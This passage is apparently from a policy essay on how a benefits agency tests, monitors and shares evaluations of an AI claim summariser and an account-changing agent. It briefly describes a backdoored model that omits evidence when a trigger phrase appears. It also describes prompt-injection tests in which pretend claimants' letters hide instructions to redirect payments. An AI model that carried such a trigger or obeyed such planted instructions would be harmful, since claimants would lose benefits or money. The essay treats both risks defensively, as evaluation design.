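The next entry lists each supplier claim that the agency relies on, the evidence for it and the conditions attached. The agency records its finding on each condition instead of ticking a box. For the developer's omission rate, it might record that long files and claimants' own letters fall outside the tested conditions. The rate would then be a reason to try the model, but not evidence of how it performs in this use.

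When a vendor runs tests for a federal agency, OMB wants the results to be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them where practicable. An accuracy figure with no description of the test is not nearly detailed enough. OMB also bars contract terms that would stop officials from discussing the vendor's test methods and results within the agency.

### A test on 300 past claims

The agency randomly picks 300 of the claims it decided last year. An experienced officer reads each complete file, without seeing the summary or the original decision, and lists the evidence that could affect the result. A second officer independently reads 60 of the files. The assistant then summarises all 300 in the configuration that staff will use, and a reviewer compares each summary with the list for that file.

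The second readings show how often an experienced officer misses something important, which gives the agency a baseline. A 1% omission rate could be a serious problem if officers miss almost nothing, but an improvement if they miss 4%.

The agency should set its limit before seeing any results. Here it requires the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious omissions to be no more than about 1%. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 300 files with no serious omissions would just meet this limit.

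| Files tested | Serious omissions | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 7,750 | 3 | 0.04% | 0.1% |

If three omissions appear in 300 files, the observed rate is 1%, but the assistant fails because the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. At this agency, a 1% rate would produce 600 faulty summaries a year, and a 2.6% rate about 1,550. The software firm might fix the problem by splitting long files differently. The agency would then have to test the new version on fresh files, since a fix designed around the three known letters would be expected to find them.

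A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. An assistant whose true rate of serious omissions is 0.5%, well within the limit, would still fail a 300-file test 78% of the time. The agency could instead plan for 775 files and allow up to three omissions, which gives the same 1% bound. A good assistant would have a better chance of passing, but officers would have to read more than twice as many files.

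The overall result can also hide poor performance on rarer claims. If 5% of claims involve epilepsy, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if all 15 files are clean, the upper bound for epilepsy claims is still 18%. If the assistant dropped a letter from one epilepsy file in ten, all 15 would be clean about one time in five.

To get a 1% bound for epilepsy, the agency needs 300 epilepsy files. It should select them by claim type, because a random sample would need 6,000 claims to include that many. Doing the same for 20 types of claim would also take 6,000 files, more than most agencies could review. The agency should therefore start with the types most likely to cause trouble, such as those with handwritten notes or evidence scattered over many years. For the others, it can accept a looser bound of about 5%, which takes 60 clean files, or have officers work without the assistant.

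### How many omissions the officers catch

The agency's procedure is for an officer to review every summary, but experiments have found that reviewers often miss an AI system's errors. The agency therefore needs to measure how often its own officers miss them. It gives twenty officers six practice claims each, mixed in with their ordinary work, and deliberately leaves an important letter out of three of the six summaries, for a total of 60 omissions. The practice claims are copies of closed ones, so no real claimant is at risk.

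If the officers notice 42 of the 60, the catch rate is 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could be just under 60%. With an observed error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 70%, officers would decide 0.3% of claims, or about 180 a year, without an important letter. Using the pessimistic value for both rates raises this to about 640 a year.

The agency should also look at each officer's results. An average of 70% could come from 14 officers who caught everything and six who caught nothing, and those six would need different work or better training. The measured rate is probably too high, since officers who suspect an exercise tend to read more carefully.

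Officers find a missing letter by reading the file, but the assistant saves the most time when they don't read it. If the average time an officer spends with a file falls by half in the first three months, the agency can no longer rely on the catch rate it measured at the start.

### Retesting, monitoring and a named owner

The agency writes down in advance what will trigger a new test. Its list includes a new model version, new instructions, a different scanner, a change in benefits law and any supplier report of a defect that could affect summaries. It also sets a schedule for regular tests, for which OMB suggests quarterly or twice-yearly evaluations as examples. OMB encourages contract terms that require a new version to meet performance standards before release, or require the vendor to return to the old version if the new one fails.

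Retesting takes much less time than the first test because the lists of important evidence already exist. Comparing 300 new summaries with them might take 50 hours. The agency should replace some of the files each year so that nobody gradually tunes the assistant to a familiar set. It also has to keep the files out of the model's training data. OMB requires federal contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent, and this protects both the claimants and the test.

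After launch, an experienced officer reads ten randomly chosen current files in full each week and compares them with the summaries. If the true omission rate is 1%, the officer has only a 6% chance of finding two or more omissions in any given four weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance is 60%. The agency could therefore suspend the assistant and investigate after two omissions in four weeks. This check would be slow to reveal a small decline, but it would add 520 files a year to the evidence as long as the product stayed the same.

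The agency can also count the appeals that succeed because of evidence already in the file, and read a sample of the questions officers type to check whether they have started asking for recommendations. In Ojewale and colleagues' clinic case, investigators would want to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with minimal edits. The agency could similarly track how often officers copy summaries into their decisions with minimal edits.

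The fallback is for officers to work from the full file, as they did before. This is realistic only if the agency keeps enough people who can do it and can tolerate a backlog for a few weeks. The agency could check whether this is still true by working without the assistant for one day each quarter.

Finally, a named person accepts the remaining risk. This should be the head of disability decisions, not the manager who bought the software. The signed statement should include the estimate that about 180 claims a year, and possibly more than 600, will be decided without an important letter. Before that person signs, someone who did not work on the project reviews the file. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A small agency might have to borrow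 a qualified reviewer from another agency.

### What the file costs

| Work | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Describing the use, worst error, product and configuration | 20 |
| Getting the supplier's evidence and checking its assumptions | 40 |
| Selecting past files and clearing them for the test | 40 |
| Reading 300 files at 90 minutes each | 450 |
| Reading 60 of them a second time | 90 |
| Comparing 300 summaries with the lists at 10 minutes each | 50 |
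| Working through 120 practice claims at one hour each | 120 |
| Planning the monitoring and fallback, and independent review | 30 |
| **Total** | **840** |

At $60 an hour, this comes to about $50,000. If the assistant saves ten minutes on each of 60,000 claims, or 10,000 hours a year, the file takes about a twelfth of the hours saved in the first year. Monitoring ten files a week adds about 870 hours a year. The estimate is most sensitive to reading time, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. Testing 3,000 files to reach a 0.1% bound would take about 5,000 hours, counting one reading of each file and the comparisons.

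The agency can spare the time for the 300-file test, but a smaller office may not be able to. An office that handles 2,000 claims a year would save only 333 hours annually, so it would need two and a half years to recover the hours spent on the same file.

### What the agency cannot check

Only the agency can verify facts about its own work, such as what its files look like, which letters could change a decision, how many omissions its officers catch, what the assistant has permission to do and whether the fallback works. A supplier could help design these checks but could not carry them out from its own offices.

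The agency can accept outside evidence for some other facts, such as the security of the developer's servers, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the record of which version was running, and results on a shared set of claim files. It should follow NASA's approach to outside certification and ask which version and use the evidence covers, and how closely they match its own. If a certificate covers another version, the agency should keep it on file but not rely on it.

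The agency cannot verify some facts at all, such as what was in the training data or whether the weights on the developer's servers are the ones the safety report covers. It also cannot rule out hidden behaviour. A model could in principle summarise every ordinary file properly but leave out evidence whenever a particular phrase appears. If none of the 300 files contained the phrase, the test could not reveal this, because the 3/n bound applies only to files like those in the sample. Ojewale and colleagues cite work on the limits of judging very large models by probing their behaviour, and argue for better records of how organisations build and run them. Such records would help an investigator afterwards but would not reveal the hidden phrase.

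The file should list these points as unknown and state what would limit the damage. The assistant can read files but not change them, an officer reads the evidence, and the weekly check covers files chosen at random. The agency could also have another developer's model summarise some of the files and look into any disagreements, though both models might miss the same letter.

### A spelling aid and an account agent

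The same agency might use both a spelling aid in its word processor and an agent that can change claimants' accounts. How much it checks each tool should depend on the worst credible error that tool could make.

| | Spelling aid | Claim summariser | Account agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible error | A wrong drug name in a letter | A refusal made without key evidence | Payments stopped, or sent to a thief, for many people at once |
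| Test before use | An hour with medical terms | 300 past claims | Thousands of simulated actions, attempts to trick it, and a trial in which it cannot act |
| Human check | The writer sees each suggestion | An officer reads the evidence | An officer approves harmful or irreversible actions |
| Reason to retest | New AI features | A change in version, configuration, files or law | The same, with the test complete before the change takes effect |
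| Staff time | About 2 hours | 840 hours | Several thousand hours |

The file for the spelling aid can fit on half a page. It names the product and its owner, records that staff have turned off automatic correction for drug names, and includes an instruction for staff to review the product again if the vendor adds a summariser.

The deployer needs a different kind of evidence for the agent, because a low error rate is not enough. If the agent takes 5,000 actions a day, an error rate of 0.1% means five daily mistakes. It could also make many mistakes at once, for example by misreading a rule about missing forms and suspending thousands of payments overnight.

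The agency should therefore limit what the agent can do, however well it performs in tests. It might cap the agent at 50 account changes an hour, hold changes of bank details for two days while it notifies the claimant, and require an officer to approve every suspension. Separate, conventional software should enforce these limits. The agency can test that software thoroughly, which it cannot do with the model, and the cap will still work if the model behaves unexpectedly.

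The Morrison Foerster summary of the OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and has the practical ability to step in. Watching is probably enough when the agent asks a claimant for a missing form, since a mistaken request does little harm. It is not enough when the agent stops payments, because a claimant could miss the rent before anyone noticed.

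Before the agent acts on any real account, it should propose actions for a month while officers compare them with their own decisions. Testers should also send it letters from pretend claimants that contain hidden instructions, such as a request to send payments to a new bank account, and check whether the agent follows them.

### A thousand offices and one set of files

Critics can object that thousands of deployers would duplicate each other's work. If 1,000 benefits offices each spent 840 hours, they would spend 840,000 hours in total, mostly reading similar files to answer much the same question.

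Shared tests would cut this work by roughly 60%. One body could assemble 3,000 claim files and have officers list the important evidence in each, with second readings for a fifth of them. At the same reading speed, this would take 5,400 hours, plus 500 hours per assistant to compare its summaries with the officers' lists. Each office would still spend about 320 hours describing its use, checking the supplier's assumptions, measuring its officers' catch rate and testing 60 of its own files. The total for 1,000 offices and one assistant would be about 326,000 hours.

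Sixty local files are too few to establish a low error rate, but they can reveal that an office differs from the rest. If the shared test puts the omission rate at 0.1%, an office with that rate has less than a 1 in 500 chance of finding two or more omissions in 60 files. An office that does find two probably has different scans, files or configuration, and should run a full test.

Offices could also pool the results of tests they have already run. Ten offices with 300 clean files each have 3,000 between them, which bounds their average rate at about 0.1%. But the bound for any single office is still 1%, unless it has good reason to think that its files and configuration match the others'.

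A shared test can also give every office the same blind spot. If all 3,000 files put the oldest letter first, no office will learn from them what happens when the newest is first. The Federal Reserve similarly warns banks that models relying on common data or methods can go wrong together. Offices should therefore add unusual files to the shared set when they find them.

Those files contain medical records, and a set that hundreds of offices could copy would soon leak. It would be safer for one custodian to keep the files, remove identifying details, run each assistant on them, and publish the method and results. The custodian would also have to replace some files every year, in case a developer had trained a model on them.

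The federal government has part of what this would require. OMB directed GSA to create an online repository where agencies can share tools, standard contract clauses and negotiated prices for AI. Only executive branch agencies can use it, so a state or city benefits office could not. OMB's memo also does not require anyone to contribute test files or results. The bank regulators' guidance allows outside parties to do validation, so a group of banks could commission one evaluation and each add a local check.

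Small offices would gain the most from pooling. The office with 2,000 claims a year would recover its 320 hours in just under a year, not counting monitoring, compared with two and a half years for the full test.
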